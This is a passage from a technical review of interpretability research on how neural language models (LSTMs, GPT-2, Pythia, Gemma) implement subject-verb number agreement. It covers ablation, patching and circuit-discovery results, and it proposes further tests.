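### Units that store number and units that follow the last noun

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, searched the same LSTM for the units responsible for number agreement. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured agreement on seven kinds of sentence, from "The boy greets the guy" to "The boy near the car kindly greets the guy". Only two units, when set to zero, consistently reduced accuracy to about chance in sentences with an attractor. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10 percentage points.

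| Beginning of the sentence | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy __ | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boys __ | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars __ | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car __ | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boys near the cars __ | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

Unit 776 matters only after plural subjects and unit 988 only after singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues call them *long-range number units*.

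An LSTM unit has a memory value that it updates at every word:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate.

The candidate is a value between −1 and 1 that depends on the current word and the network's previous state. The two gates lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the candidate to let in. These invented values show how the plural unit could store the number of "boys":

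| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.9 |

At "boys", the unit discards its old value and stores a new one. The input gate then closes, so "car" has no effect. If both gates were at 0.5 when the network read "car", the memory would become 0.5 × −0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.05, and the grammatical number would be almost lost. A third gate releases the stored value just before the network predicts the verb.

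The real gates behaved much like this, except that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this may help with compound nouns such as "guard dogs", where the verb agrees with the second noun.

Removing either unit did not hurt performance on "The boys __", so the LSTM must also encode number somewhere else. Probes trained at the subject on the remaining units still predicted its number correctly for several words, but their predictions reversed at the attractor. The researchers identified ten *short-range units* that encode the number of the most recent noun. Removing them lowered accuracy on sentences without an intervening noun more than removing ten random units did.

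The short-range units implement the nearest-noun rule, but the network as a whole usually overrides it. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, its long-range units almost always still held the correct grammatical number. They suggest that the short-range units may have interfered, though they did not test this.

#### A unit that tracks the subject and its verb

The long-range units work only if their gates close after the subject and reopen at the right verb. To find what controls the gates, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression on the network's activity to predict roughly how many phrases were still unfinished at each word. They chose the sentences so that this count did not simply grow with a word's position. A small group of units had especially large weights in the regression, and removing the group lowered accuracy on most of the tests with attractors.

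One of these, unit 1150, was active from the subject until its verb and switched off immediately afterward, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. Its connections to the long-range units pushed their forget gates toward 1 and their input gates toward 0, the settings that protect a stored number, much more strongly than connections from other units did.

The connections of unit 1150 show what it could do. The evidence that the LSTM depends on it is weaker, because removing it alone did not reduce accuracy to chance.

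All seven kinds of sentence begin with the subject, so the long-range units might store the number of the first noun. Unit 1150 is partial evidence against this, because it keeps the number past the verb of a relative clause and releases it at the main verb. A first-noun rule specifies which noun's number to store but doesn't explain this timing. However, simple counting could also produce the timing, if the network added one at each "that" and subtracted one at the next verb.

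### A limit on nested sentences

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) repeated the search in Italian, using Gulordava and colleagues' Italian LSTM and 19 more that differed only in their random starting parameters. Every network relied on a handful of long-range units. When a singular attractor followed a plural subject, removing three units or fewer reduced accuracy to chance. Removing more made the networks choose the singular verb most of the time, so singular was their default. The networks also had separate long-range units for grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives share with the noun they describe.

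A mechanism this small should be able to store the number of only one noun at a time. That is enough for "The son says that the friend next to the boys knows", because the network can release the number of "son" at "says" and then store the number of "friend". In "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the network must still hold the number of "son" when it reaches "girl". The short-range units then have to carry the number of "girl", and "fathers" overwrites it. Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would fail on the inner verb, "loves", but not on the outer one, "avoids", even though "avoids" is much further from its subject.

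The table gives the Italian network's results on the second subject's verb when the two subjects differed in number:

| Beginning of the sentence, translated | Long-range units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The son says that the boys __ | free | almost no errors |
| The son says that the friends next to the boy __ | free | almost no errors |
| The son that the boys __ | holding "son" | many errors, but better than chance |
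| The son that the girls next to the father __ | holding "son" | worse than chance |

The network stayed above chance on the outer verb of both nested types, as predicted. Lakretz and colleagues found that, on the inner verb in the last row, the network mostly followed the number of the *main* subject, which the long-range units were still storing. A network that scores below chance is therefore not necessarily following the nearest noun. In later tests, transformers also scored below chance on the same kind of inner verb. But a transformer can access every earlier word, so a shortage of storage units would not explain its errors in the same way.

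In the second row, the correct noun is neither the first nor the nearest, and the researchers varied the number of all three nouns independently. Near-perfect accuracy there rules out the nearest-noun rule and both versions of the first-noun rule for this network. Recordings from the most important long-range unit support this, since it dropped the first subject's number after "says" and then stored the second's. A rule based on local cues could still produce these results if it discarded the stored number at a "that" after a verb but kept it at a "that" after a noun. The researchers did not look for an Italian counterpart of unit 1150, so they cannot say what controls the gates.

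#### The same sentences with people

Lakretz and colleagues reasoned that if people also track number with a small specialized mechanism, they should make errors in the same places. They showed sentences of these four types to 61 Italian speakers, one word every half second, and asked them to report anything unacceptable. Some sentences had a verb with the wrong number, and the researchers measured how often people missed it.

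The first prediction was that a difference in number between the two subjects would cause more trouble at the inner verb than at the outer one. It did, even though the outer verb is always further from its subject. The second prediction was that people would do worse on the inner verb when a phrase such as "next to the fathers" separated it from its subject. They made somewhat more errors, but the increase was not statistically reliable. On the hardest inner verbs, where the network was worse than chance, people were slightly better than chance. They had practiced on 40 sentences per session and received feedback after every answer. Lampinen later argued that this kind of preparation makes such comparisons unfair to models.

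Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the LSTM does not process nesting recursively. A recursive procedure would handle inner and outer clauses the same way, but this network uses short-range units for the inner clause and long-range units for the outer one. They leave open whether people use a different kind of process or the same kind with more capacity, since people can usually keep track of two subjects separated from their verbs but struggle with three.

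### Neurons in GPT-2

Transformers do not have to store number in this way, because attention can fetch it from the subject's position. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for the neurons involved in five sizes of GPT-2 and in two other models, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They patched one neuron at a time, using pairs that differed in the subject's number. They measured the change in the ratio of the wrong verb's probability to the right verb's:

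effect = (ratio after the change / ratio before the change) − 1.

Suppose the ratio for "The athlete" is 0.02, and replacing the whole word with "athletes" raises it to 20. The effect is 20/0.02 − 1 = 999. For a change of the whole subject, this measure is related to the agreement gap:

1 + effect = exp(gap for the singular subject + gap for the plural subject).

An effect of 1,000 therefore corresponds to two gaps that add up to about 6.9. The researchers averaged the effects rather than their logarithms, so a few sentences with very confident predictions can dominate the result.

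The study used six sentence types. The last column describes how the effect of the most influential neurons in GPT-2 changed from the lowest layer to the highest:

| Example | Nearest-noun rule | First-noun rule | Effect across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete confuses | right | right | keeps rising |
| The friend that the lawyers like | right | wrong | keeps rising |
| The kids gently admire | right | right | peaks, then falls to zero |
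| The father openly and deliberately avoids | right | right | peaks, then falls to zero |
| The mother behind the cars approves | wrong | right | peaks, then falls to zero |
| The farmer that the parents love confuses | wrong | right | peaks, then falls to zero |

Finlayson and colleagues attribute the two patterns in the last column to distinct mechanisms, one for verbs directly after their subject and one for verbs separated from it. A single adverb between subject and verb is enough to produce the second pattern, so the difference depends on adjacency, which is a matter of word order. Neither pattern matches a linear rule. The nearest-noun rule gives the right verb in two of the four sentence types that show the second pattern, and the first-noun rule gives the wrong verb in one of the two types that show the first.

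A simpler explanation may also be possible, with only one way of choosing a noun. When the subject comes directly before the verb, GPT-2 predicts the verb at the subject's own position, so neurons there can influence the prediction up to the last layer. When another word intervenes, attention first has to move the subject's number to a later position, and after that, changes at the subject's position no longer affect the prediction. If the patches acted at the subject's position, their effect had to fall to zero in the highest layers whenever anything separated the subject from the verb.

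This would also explain why XLNet showed the second pattern for all six sentence types. XLNet predicts each word at a separate placeholder position, so it never makes the prediction at the subject's position. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the result to XLNet's training on rearranged word orders, which they think kept it from developing separate mechanisms.

GPT-2 could not choose between two mechanisms just by checking whether the last word is a noun. "The friend that the lawyers" and "The mother behind the cars" both end in a plural noun, but only "lawyers" is the subject of the next verb. To treat them differently, the model must use either sentence structure or a cue such as the word "that".

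At least one of the two linear rules gives the right answer for each sentence type in the table, so a model could pass all six by switching between them. But the strength of GPT-2's preferences shows that it followed neither rule strictly. The plural noun "friends" greatly weakened its preference for the correct singular verb in "The friends that the lawyer __" and strengthened its preference for the plural verb in "The friends that the lawyers __", whereas a nearest-noun mechanism would ignore "friends" in both.

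### Features at the start of a modifier

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses features from sparse autoencoders instead to study agreement in Pythia-70M. The sentences come from Finlayson and colleagues' materials and have four forms:

- simple: "The parents __"
- inside a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers __"
- across a relative clause: "The athlete that the managers like __"
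- across a prepositional phrase: "The secretaries near the cars __"

The two sentences in each pair differ only in the number of the subject whose verb comes next.

The study describes two pathways for agreement across a relative clause. In one, features that detect the subject's number can promote matching verbs directly. In the other, features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the number to the end of the clause, where other features promote the matching verb form. These pathways belong to a circuit of 86 features and error terms that reproduces only 21% of Pythia-70M's preference, so much of what the model does with these sentences lies outside the circuit.

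The detectors for the start of a phrase seem to be the best evidence of structure, since linear rules don't use phrases, but they may be responding only to particular words. In the four sentence types, such a phrase always begins with a word such as "near" or "that", so a feature that responds to those words would get the same label. Two cases missing from these types would distinguish a structural detector from a word detector. In "The guard the doctors liked", a relative clause begins without "that", so only a structural detector should respond. In "The guard said that the doctors", "that" does not begin a phrase describing the guard, so a word detector should respond and a structural one should not.

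The method of selection raises another doubt about the label. The study chose features by estimating the effect of patching each one, and in its simplest form the estimate is

effect ≈ sensitivity × (activity in the other sentence − activity in this one),

where the sensitivity is how much the verb preference changes when the feature's activity changes slightly. "Near" is the same word in both sentences of a pair, so a feature that only detected the start of a phrase would have an estimated effect of zero. The selected features must therefore also respond to the number of the noun before the phrase. They may be places where the model holds the subject's number at "near" or "that", in which case "boundary detector" describes only half of what they do.

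The circuits for prepositional phrases and relative clauses share more than 85% of their features. Both a structural rule and the first-noun rule predict this overlap. A structural rule predicts it because both kinds of phrase modify the head noun and neither changes which noun the verb agrees with. The first-noun rule predicts it because nothing after the first noun affects the verb. The overlap does make it less likely that the model learns a separate shortcut for each type of phrase.

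The other two circuits are simpler. For "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers", features that detect the subject's number feed directly into features that promote verbs. In both, the subject is the last noun, so the nearest-noun rule would work. The two sentence types with more complex circuits exclude that rule when their nouns differ in number, but the first-noun rule would still work. As with GPT-2, a model could pass all four by switching between the two rules.

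*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* also finds two routes in Pythia-70m when other words separate the subject from the verb. One goes directly from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. The other has an extra step, in which a singular feature and a plural feature compete to control a third feature that selects plural verbs. In part of this second route, the singular feature suppresses plural verbs by default, and a plural noun removes this suppression by suppressing the singular feature. The same sequence appears with prepositional phrases and relative clauses.

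### A number signal that works in two languages

If a model stores grammatical number in a general form, the same signal might work in more than one language. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, tested this in Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, with English and Spanish sentences. In both languages, the sentences come in pairs, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. Each subject contains a relative clause, as in "The executive that embarrassed the manager has".

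In both languages, patching pointed mainly to one attention head, much as one head stood out in Yao and colleagues' study of Pythia-1b. This head, number 7 in layer 13, adds a vector at the last position before the verb. The vector varies between sentences mainly along one direction, with singular subjects toward one end and plural subjects toward the other. A few MLP neurons then read this signal. The most important one promotes plural verbs such as "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and singular verbs such as "is" and "has" when its value is negative.

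Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction they had found in English, d, and used it to change the head's output on Spanish sentences:

new output = old output ± α × d,

where α sets the strength of the change. Adding the direction after a singular Spanish subject made the model prefer the plural verb, and subtracting it after a plural subject did the opposite. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same, so the change affected number without disrupting the rest of the sentence. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B have heads with the same role. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb but fully reversed it only after plural subjects.

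These experiments show how the model turns a number into a verb form, but provide much less evidence about how it picked the noun. The head spreads its attention broadly over the sentence rather than focusing on the subject, and patching showed that "that" and the verb after it had already received information about the subject by the middle layers. The model may therefore have selected the noun earlier, when attention copied the subject's number to those words. The nearest-noun rule would fail on one sentence of every pair, but the model could have selected the first noun, since every sentence begins with its subject.

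*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* extends the comparison to 29 languages and several model families. Its prompts read "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense:" followed by a pronoun. Among languages whose verbs change with their subject, patching tended to highlight the same heads. English was more like these languages when the subject was "he" or "she", which is when English verbs take a special ending. But the pronoun comes directly before the verb, so agreeing with the nearest noun or pronoun would always give the right form. The results therefore concern how a model produces the verb form and provide no evidence about how it finds a subject among several nouns.

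### A GPT-2 circuit for names

In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) searched the smallest GPT-2 for a set of attention heads sufficient for agreement. The basic prompt is a single name, such as "Alice", after which the model should prefer "walks" to "walk". Africa ranked the heads by the effect of patching them, added them one at a time, and replaced the output of all the others with activity from randomly chosen prompts. Twelve of the model's 144 heads reached 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for the full model.

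This is weak evidence of an agreement mechanism. The correct verb is singular in every basic prompt, so a model that always preferred singular verbs would score 100%, as would the nearest-noun and first-noun rules. "Alice and Bob" is a harder test because it takes a plural verb although both names are singular. Both rules fail here, but a rule that chooses the plural whenever it finds "and" would succeed. Even after Africa added 11 more heads, the circuit scored only 53%, while the full model scored 88%, so the circuit lacks most of what GPT-2 uses to recognize this kind of plural subject.

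The method may explain the gap, because adding heads one at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination, and the search left out the MLP neurons, which contributed substantially in Gemma. Many of the twelve heads, especially in the later layers, also attended strongly to "Alice" whatever the structure of the sentence. Africa considers it entirely possible that these heads respond to the first word or to a proper noun and have nothing to do with agreement.

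## A Pythia agreement circuit tested against each rule

Yao and colleagues tested their agreement circuit for Pythia-1b on more kinds of sentence than most of the studies above did, including one in which another noun comes before the subject. They studied how the circuit develops during training and did not ask which rule it follows, so the comparison with the three rules here is this report's interpretation of their measurements.

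### How they found the circuit

They searched with 400 minimal pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". All the nouns referred to people, and only the subject's number changed within a pair. The other noun was singular in half of the pairs and plural in the rest. They kept a separate 192 pairs for testing.

For any group of components, they calculated two scores from the agreement gap. *Sufficiency* is the share defined earlier for patching, and it is 100% if swapping the components' activity between the two sentences has the same effect as changing the subject itself. *Necessity* measures the effect of setting the components to their average activity:

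necessity = (gap before ablation − gap after ablation) / gap before ablation.

It is 100% if the ablation leaves no preference for either verb.

Pythia-1b has 128 attention heads, and Yao and colleagues measured both scores for each one at the position where the model predicts the verb. It also has 131,072 MLP neurons at every position, so they first ranked the neurons with a cheaper estimate called relevance patching:

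score = average of (activity × sensitivity).

As in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the sensitivity is the effect of a slight change in a neuron's activity, measured here on the agreement gap. A neuron with an activity of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.05 would score 0.1. Sensitivities can be misleading because a network often responds differently to small and large changes. Relevance patching reduces this problem by calculating sensitivities in a simplified copy of the model, with a fixed linear step in place of every nonlinear one. *RelP* (2025) tested the method on agreement in Pythia-70M, where it found more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients, an established alternative. Yao and colleagues used the ranking only to suggest candidates, which they then checked by ablation and patching.

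### The final circuit

The circuit in the fully trained model has 18 neurons and one attention head:

- Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns. One of them has an average activity of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that are not nouns.
- Head L13 H7 (head 7 in layer 13, counting from zero) carries the number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The main head that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in Gemma 2B has the same label, but only by coincidence.
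- Eight neurons in the last two layers affect the choice of verb form. Three favor the correct form. The other five work against it, and ablating all five increases the gap by about 25%.

Averaging the whole circuit reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so its necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%. Swapping it changes the gap to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency of 83%. Using all 114,688 neurons in the same layers and positions instead of 18 raises the scores only slightly, to 83% and 88%.

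Yao and colleagues assembled the circuit partly by hand. They began with 21 promising neurons and removed three that made little difference, and they do not claim that the result is the smallest or best possible circuit. It also omits some known contributors, including a weaker attention head (L15 H2) and neurons at the preposition. They left out layer 0 at the subject because ablating it damaged the model's predictions too severely. They suggest that the model may first compute the noun's number in this layer.

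The head outputs a 256-dimensional vector, but a single direction carries almost all of its effect on agreement. Swapping only that direction gives a sufficiency of 71%, while swapping everything else gives −3%. One direction can indicate singular or plural but not also which noun is the source, so the model must select the noun before this point, either in earlier layers or through the head's attention weights.

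### How the circuit changed during training

The model learned agreement long before it had this circuit. Through step 512 of 143,000, every model in the study got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia-1b got 99.0% right, and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m had a median of 96.9%. The strict scoring gives zero both to a model that always prefers singular verbs and to one that matches the verb to the preceding noun. The early scores therefore cannot show when the models passed between the two phases that *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* describes.

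The table shows Pythia-1b after that point. "Neurons needed" is the estimated number of top-ranked subject neurons required for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50% without the rest of the circuit. The last column gives the lower of the leading head's two scores.

| Training step | Neurons needed | Leading head | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | L15 H7 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 83 | L15 H7 | 51% |
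| 8,000 | 42 | L15 H7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | L13 H7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | L13 H7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | L13 H7 | 67% |

In eight of the ten versions of Pythia-410m, the number of neurons needed fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end of training. The other two had sudden setbacks in training. One of them replaced all 12 of the neurons it had needed at step 50,000, but its agreement accuracy did not fall. The leading head changed in six of the ten versions.

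To see whether the neurons changed along with the heads, Yao and colleagues patched each neuron twice, once normally and once while holding a head at its original value. Any effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through that head. Neurons that acted through L15 H7 early in training gradually came to act through L13 H7.

A new head does not necessarily mean a new rule. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which also studied Pythia models, found that a circuit's algorithm often stays the same while its components change. These measurements cannot confirm that for agreement, because every pair in the accuracy test begins with its subject. A model could have switched between the first-noun rule and the structural rule without any change in its score.

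### The nearest-noun rule

In the first activation patching example, swapping the output of head L13 H7 moved the gap 68% of the way to its value on the other sentence. Both sentences have the same noun nearest the verb, so the head does not follow the nearest-noun rule.

Yao and colleagues also restricted the swap to what the head reads from one position at a time:

| Position in "The guard near the doctors" | Effect of the swap |
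|---|---|
| guard | 0.380 |
| near | 0.184 |
| the | 0.002 |
| doctors | 0.016 |

The paper describes these values as fractions of the head's total effect, but they look more like sufficiencies, on the scale where the whole head scores 0.68. At step 2,000, for example, L15 H7 had a value of 0.497 at the subject, almost identical to its overall score of 49%.

The head therefore gets the subject's number mainly from the subject and partly from the preposition "near". The preposition has no number of its own, so an earlier head must have copied the subject's number there. The two-step route that *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* found in Pythia-70m also passed through the word right after the subject.

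The value of 0.016 for "doctors" means only that the head gets little information about *guard* from that position. It does not show that the head ignores the nearer noun, because the swap left "doctors" plural in both sentences.

The nearer noun has some influence. The fully trained model failed on about ten of the 192 test pairs, up from about two at step 2,000, and its errors occurred when the two nouns differed in number. The published patches change only the subject, so they do not show how the nearer noun interferes.

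The same plural-detecting neurons may respond to both nouns. An MLP neuron has the same weights at every position, so a neuron that responds to "guards" after an initial "The" might also respond to "doctors" later in the sentence. The model predicts the verb at "doctors", so a plural signal there could reach the final neurons without passing through any attention head. Yao and colleagues measured these ten neurons only on nouns at the beginning of a prompt, so measuring them at the second noun would be an easy first check.

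### The first-noun rule

The original pairs cannot distinguish the structural rule from the first-noun rule, but Yao and colleagues also tested the circuit on modified sentences:

| Beginning of the sentence | Original gap | Gap after swapping the circuit | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors __ | 3.48 | −2.30 | 83% |
| The tall guard near the doctors __ | 3.26 | −2.18 | 83% |
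| Apparently, the guard near the doctors __ | 3.00 | −1.88 | 81% |
| At the office, the guard near the doctors __ | 4.33 | −3.02 | 85% |
| The guard near the respected senior doctors __ | 3.11 | −2.43 | 88% |
| The guard near the doctors often __ | 3.70 | 0.56 | 42% |

The sentences with "tall" and "Apparently" rule out a mechanism that copies the number of the second word. The sentences with "At the office" are the most useful, because "office" is the first noun and is the same in both sentences of a pair. A model that followed the first-noun rule would choose the same verb for both. But Pythia's preference reversed when "guard" became "guards", and swapping the circuit produced 85% of that reversal. The simplest form of the first-noun rule is therefore wrong for these sentences.

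Two similar rules remain possible. One, described earlier, makes the verb agree with the first noun not introduced by a preposition. The other chooses a plural verb whenever *any* noun before the last one is plural. The circuit suggests this second rule because its ten subject neurons respond to singular nouns about as weakly as to words that are not nouns, so they may respond to "At the office" much as they would to a phrase with no noun. A model using this rule would still pass the test, since all six opening phrases contain a singular noun, such as "park", "office" or "street". It would fail on "At the offices, the guard near the clerk", which the study did not include.

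The tests with relative clauses have the same limitation. The circuit's sufficiency was 89% on sentences like "The guard that liked the doctor" and 80% on sentences like "The guard that the doctor liked", but the noun inside the clause was always singular and the subject was always the first noun. The same is true of the 80 sentences that Yao and colleagues took from Wikipedia, such as "The origins of Imagism are", where sufficiency was 82%. These results show that the circuit works with unfamiliar words and constructions, but they provide no further evidence against a first-noun rule.

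Yao and colleagues got a similar result when they took the circuit's activity from relative-clause sentences and inserted it into sentences with a prepositional phrase. Sufficiency was at least 95%. The model evidently represents the noun's number in the same form in both constructions, but that noun also came first in both.

### When an adverb comes before the verb

The circuit worked poorly on sentences such as "The guard near the doctors often". The model itself handled them well, with a slightly larger gap than without the adverb. But after the swap the gap was still 0.56, so the model continued to favor the original verb. Other components must account for much of the verb choice in these sentences.

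Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's final neurons may work only when the prediction follows a noun phrase. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they found that the circuit's sufficiency is 80% for "The guard that the doctor liked", where the prediction follows a verb.

More of the subject's number probably reaches "often" by another route than through L13 H7. When patching swaps the head's output, the rest of the model responds to the new value, including neurons outside the circuit. If L13 H7 brought most of the number to "often", the swap should have changed the verb no matter which neurons used that output.

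One such route might start from L13 H7 at the previous word, "doctors". A left-to-right model does the same computation at "doctors" whether or not "often" follows, so the head has already brought the subject's number there. A head in one of the last two layers could then copy it to "often". Swapping the output of L13 H7 at "doctors" instead of at "often" would test this. If the verb changed, the model would be using the same head plus one more step.

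The adverb does not favor any of the three rules, because the nouns and their order stay the same. But it shows that this circuit is not a general implementation of "agree with the head of the subject", because an adverb should not affect that rule. The model might select the noun in one way but pass on its number by several routes. Or it might have separate procedures for different kinds of sentence, each selecting a noun in its own way.

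### How the head finds the subject

The patches in this study mostly test what the head copies, not how it selects the positions to copy from. Both sentences in a pair have the same structure, so a head that attends to subjects would give "guard" and "guards" similar weights, and so would a head that attends to first nouns. Swapping the output of either head would have the same effect.

To test the selection, researchers have to change where a head attends. Timkey and Linzen (2026) did this in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* with four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They used sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which could continue with "blooming" if the subject is "flower" or "made" if it is "bed". At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed".

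They scored the result from 0, where the model treats the two continuations as it does after "The bed is", to 1, where it treats them as it does after "The flower is". The average fell from 0.94 before the intervention to 0.72 afterward, so the model still mostly treated "flower" as the subject. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of the simulated comparisons, which is too often to conclude that the subject heads have an unusually large effect. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, did favor the subject heads. On that measure, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of comparisons.

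Timkey and Linzen chose their heads by where they attend, whereas Yao and colleagues chose L13 H7 for its effect on the verb, so redirecting L13 H7 might matter more. In a very small model, a single attention link can be essential. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on agreement sentences in which the attractors varied in number independently of the subject. Blocking the link from the verb position to the subject in one layer reduced accuracy to about 50% in three of the four networks. The fourth also used the link in the other layer, and blocking both made it fail. This shows that the networks need a link to the subject, but not how they find the subject.

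Another approach is to look for the property that determines where a head attends. A head computes a *query* at the current position and a *key* at each position it could attend to, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders to look for a "subject" feature in the queries of an important head in Pythia-70m. Removing a feature from the query weakened the transfer of number by more than half for 11.0% of the features, but removing a random direction did the same 11.6% of the time. The method therefore revealed nothing about how the head selects the subject.

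The same study provides evidence about a construction that Yao and colleagues left out, the verb *inside* a relative clause. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, to agree with "mother". Pythia-70m can get this number from the last noun, but it also copies the plural signal from "boys" to every word of the clause. Removing that plural signal at "mother" strengthens the model's preference for a singular verb. A precise structural mechanism would not send the number of "boys" to a position where "mother" controls the verb. The model may be combining a nearest-noun route with a signal from an earlier noun, or it may have a structural rule that is imperfect in the way human agreement is. Nobody has tested whether L13 H7 in Pythia-1b also sends the outer subject's number into the clause.

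### Sentences and patches that would complete the test

The missing tests would change one noun at a time in sentences whose subject is neither the first noun nor the noun nearest the verb. The table shows whether each rule predicts that swapping the output of L13 H7 will affect the verb. Yao and colleagues did not use these proposed sentences.

| Sentence, with the noun that changes in bold | Structural rule | Nearest-noun rule | First-noun rule | First noun not introduced by a preposition |
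|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard that the **doctor(s)** liked __ | no | yes | no | no |
| At the **office(s)**, the guard near the clerk __ | no | no | yes | no |
| The **guard(s)** said the doctor near the clerk __ | no | no | yes | yes |
| The guard said the **doctor(s)** near the clerk __ | yes | no | no | no |
| The **guard(s)** that the doctor near the clerk __ | no | no | yes | yes |

In "The guard near the doctors", the nearer noun comes right before the position where the model predicts the verb. The sentence with "liked" separates the two. The sentence with "offices" tests whether the head picks up a plural noun from an opening phrase. The two sentences with "said" apply the test proposed earlier for that frame to L13 H7. If this head follows the structural rule, it should pass on the number of "doctor" but not that of "guard". The last row tests the verb inside a relative clause.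 It includes "clerk" so that the model has to get the number of "doctor" from an earlier position.

Researchers should report results as raw changes in log probability, not percentages. Before interpreting a lack of effect, they should also check that L13 H7 matters in the new sentences. The adverb result shows that the model can use another route, and a head that no longer carries grammatical number would appear unaffected by every noun.

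Even a perfect set of results would show only which noun's number the head carries. To test how the head selects that noun, researchers could use these two sentences:

- The guards near the doctor __ (are)
- The guards that the doctor __ (is)

They would run the model on the "near" sentence but replace L13 H7's attention weights with those from the "that" sentence, leaving the information at each position unchanged. If the weights depend on which noun is the subject of the next verb, the head should take less of its signal from "guards", and the preference for "are" should weaken. If nothing changes, the selection may happen earlier, when other heads copy the number from one word to another. Repeating the swap with weights from "The guards watching the doctor", where the correct verb is still "are", would control for the change of word. If the preference weakened by a similar amount there,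 the head would be responding to the new word rather than the new subject.

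## How the choice of sentences changes the circuit found

Every pair used to find the Pythia-1b circuit began with its subject. A search with different sentences might have found different components in the same model. Ahuja and colleagues showed how large this effect can be when they removed attention heads from a question-formation network. The full network scored 30% on disambiguating questions. As described earlier, one search left a subnetwork that gave structural answers, and another search, guided by different sentences, left one that gave linear answers.

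### Three subnetworks in one network

Their method, called *pruning*, attaches a gate to each attention head. The network had six layers of eight heads, so there were 48 gates. Training adjusts the gates but leaves the network's own parameters alone, and it minimizes

prediction error on the chosen sentences + penalty × number of open gates.

At the end, each gate is either fully open or fully closed, and a closed gate sets its head's output to zero. The method can therefore select from the heads a network already has, but it cannot change what any of them does. Ahuja and colleagues counted only errors on the first word of the question, and ran three searches:

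| Sentences that guided the search | Aim of the search | Accuracy on disambiguating questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous training data | few errors | 23% |
| 100 disambiguating questions | few errors | 100% |
| Both | few errors on the ambiguous data, many on the disambiguating questions | 0% |

The first search most resembles ordinary circuit discovery. It removed about 80% of the heads, and the remaining heads still answered ambiguous questions as well as the full network. The result meets the usual standards for a good circuit because it is small and reproduces the behavior. But the subnetwork that scored 0% also answered every ambiguous question correctly, so a researcher who tested only ambiguous questions could not have told the two apart.

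Forty-eight gates allow about 280 trillion combinations of heads, so a search guided by the right answers might assemble a rule that the network had never learned. The same search failed in networks with random parameters, which is some reassurance, but those networks also lack useful parts, such as heads that locate auxiliaries. Networks trained on data that favor one rule are a better control. When the training data included examples that fit only the structural rule, the search found no linear subnetwork. When Ahuja and colleagues instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, the search found no structural subnetwork. These networks had learned to form questions, so they had useful parts, but the search still could not produce the rule that their training data contradicted.

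The 0% subnetwork may not follow the first-auxiliary rule exactly. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the search rewarded any first word except "does", including "do" and "don't". For the tense task, Ahuja and colleagues searched more specifically for heads that reproduced the nearest-noun answer. They again found one subnetwork for each answer, and both remained through training. But the tense data cannot rule out the first-noun rule, so the subnetwork that gives the structural answers could be following that rule instead.

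In the question task, the search first found a linear subnetwork at about step 6,000 and a structural one at about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. A network can therefore give almost entirely linear answers while already containing a subnetwork that gives structural ones.

The search usually found neither subnetwork in networks with one head per layer, even though these networks averaged about 70% on disambiguating questions, compared with 60% for networks with four heads per layer. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain this result. The same heads may contribute to both rules, in which case closing a gate would damage both.

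Pretraining data contains many sentences that contradict the nearest-noun rule, which may have kept a complete nearest-noun mechanism from forming. However, the smaller Pythia models went through a phase of matching the verb to the preceding noun, and components from that phase could remain. Researchers could look for them by repeating the three searches in Pythia on "The guard near the doctors", once with "is" as the target and once with "are".

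### Circuits that differ without a difference in mechanism

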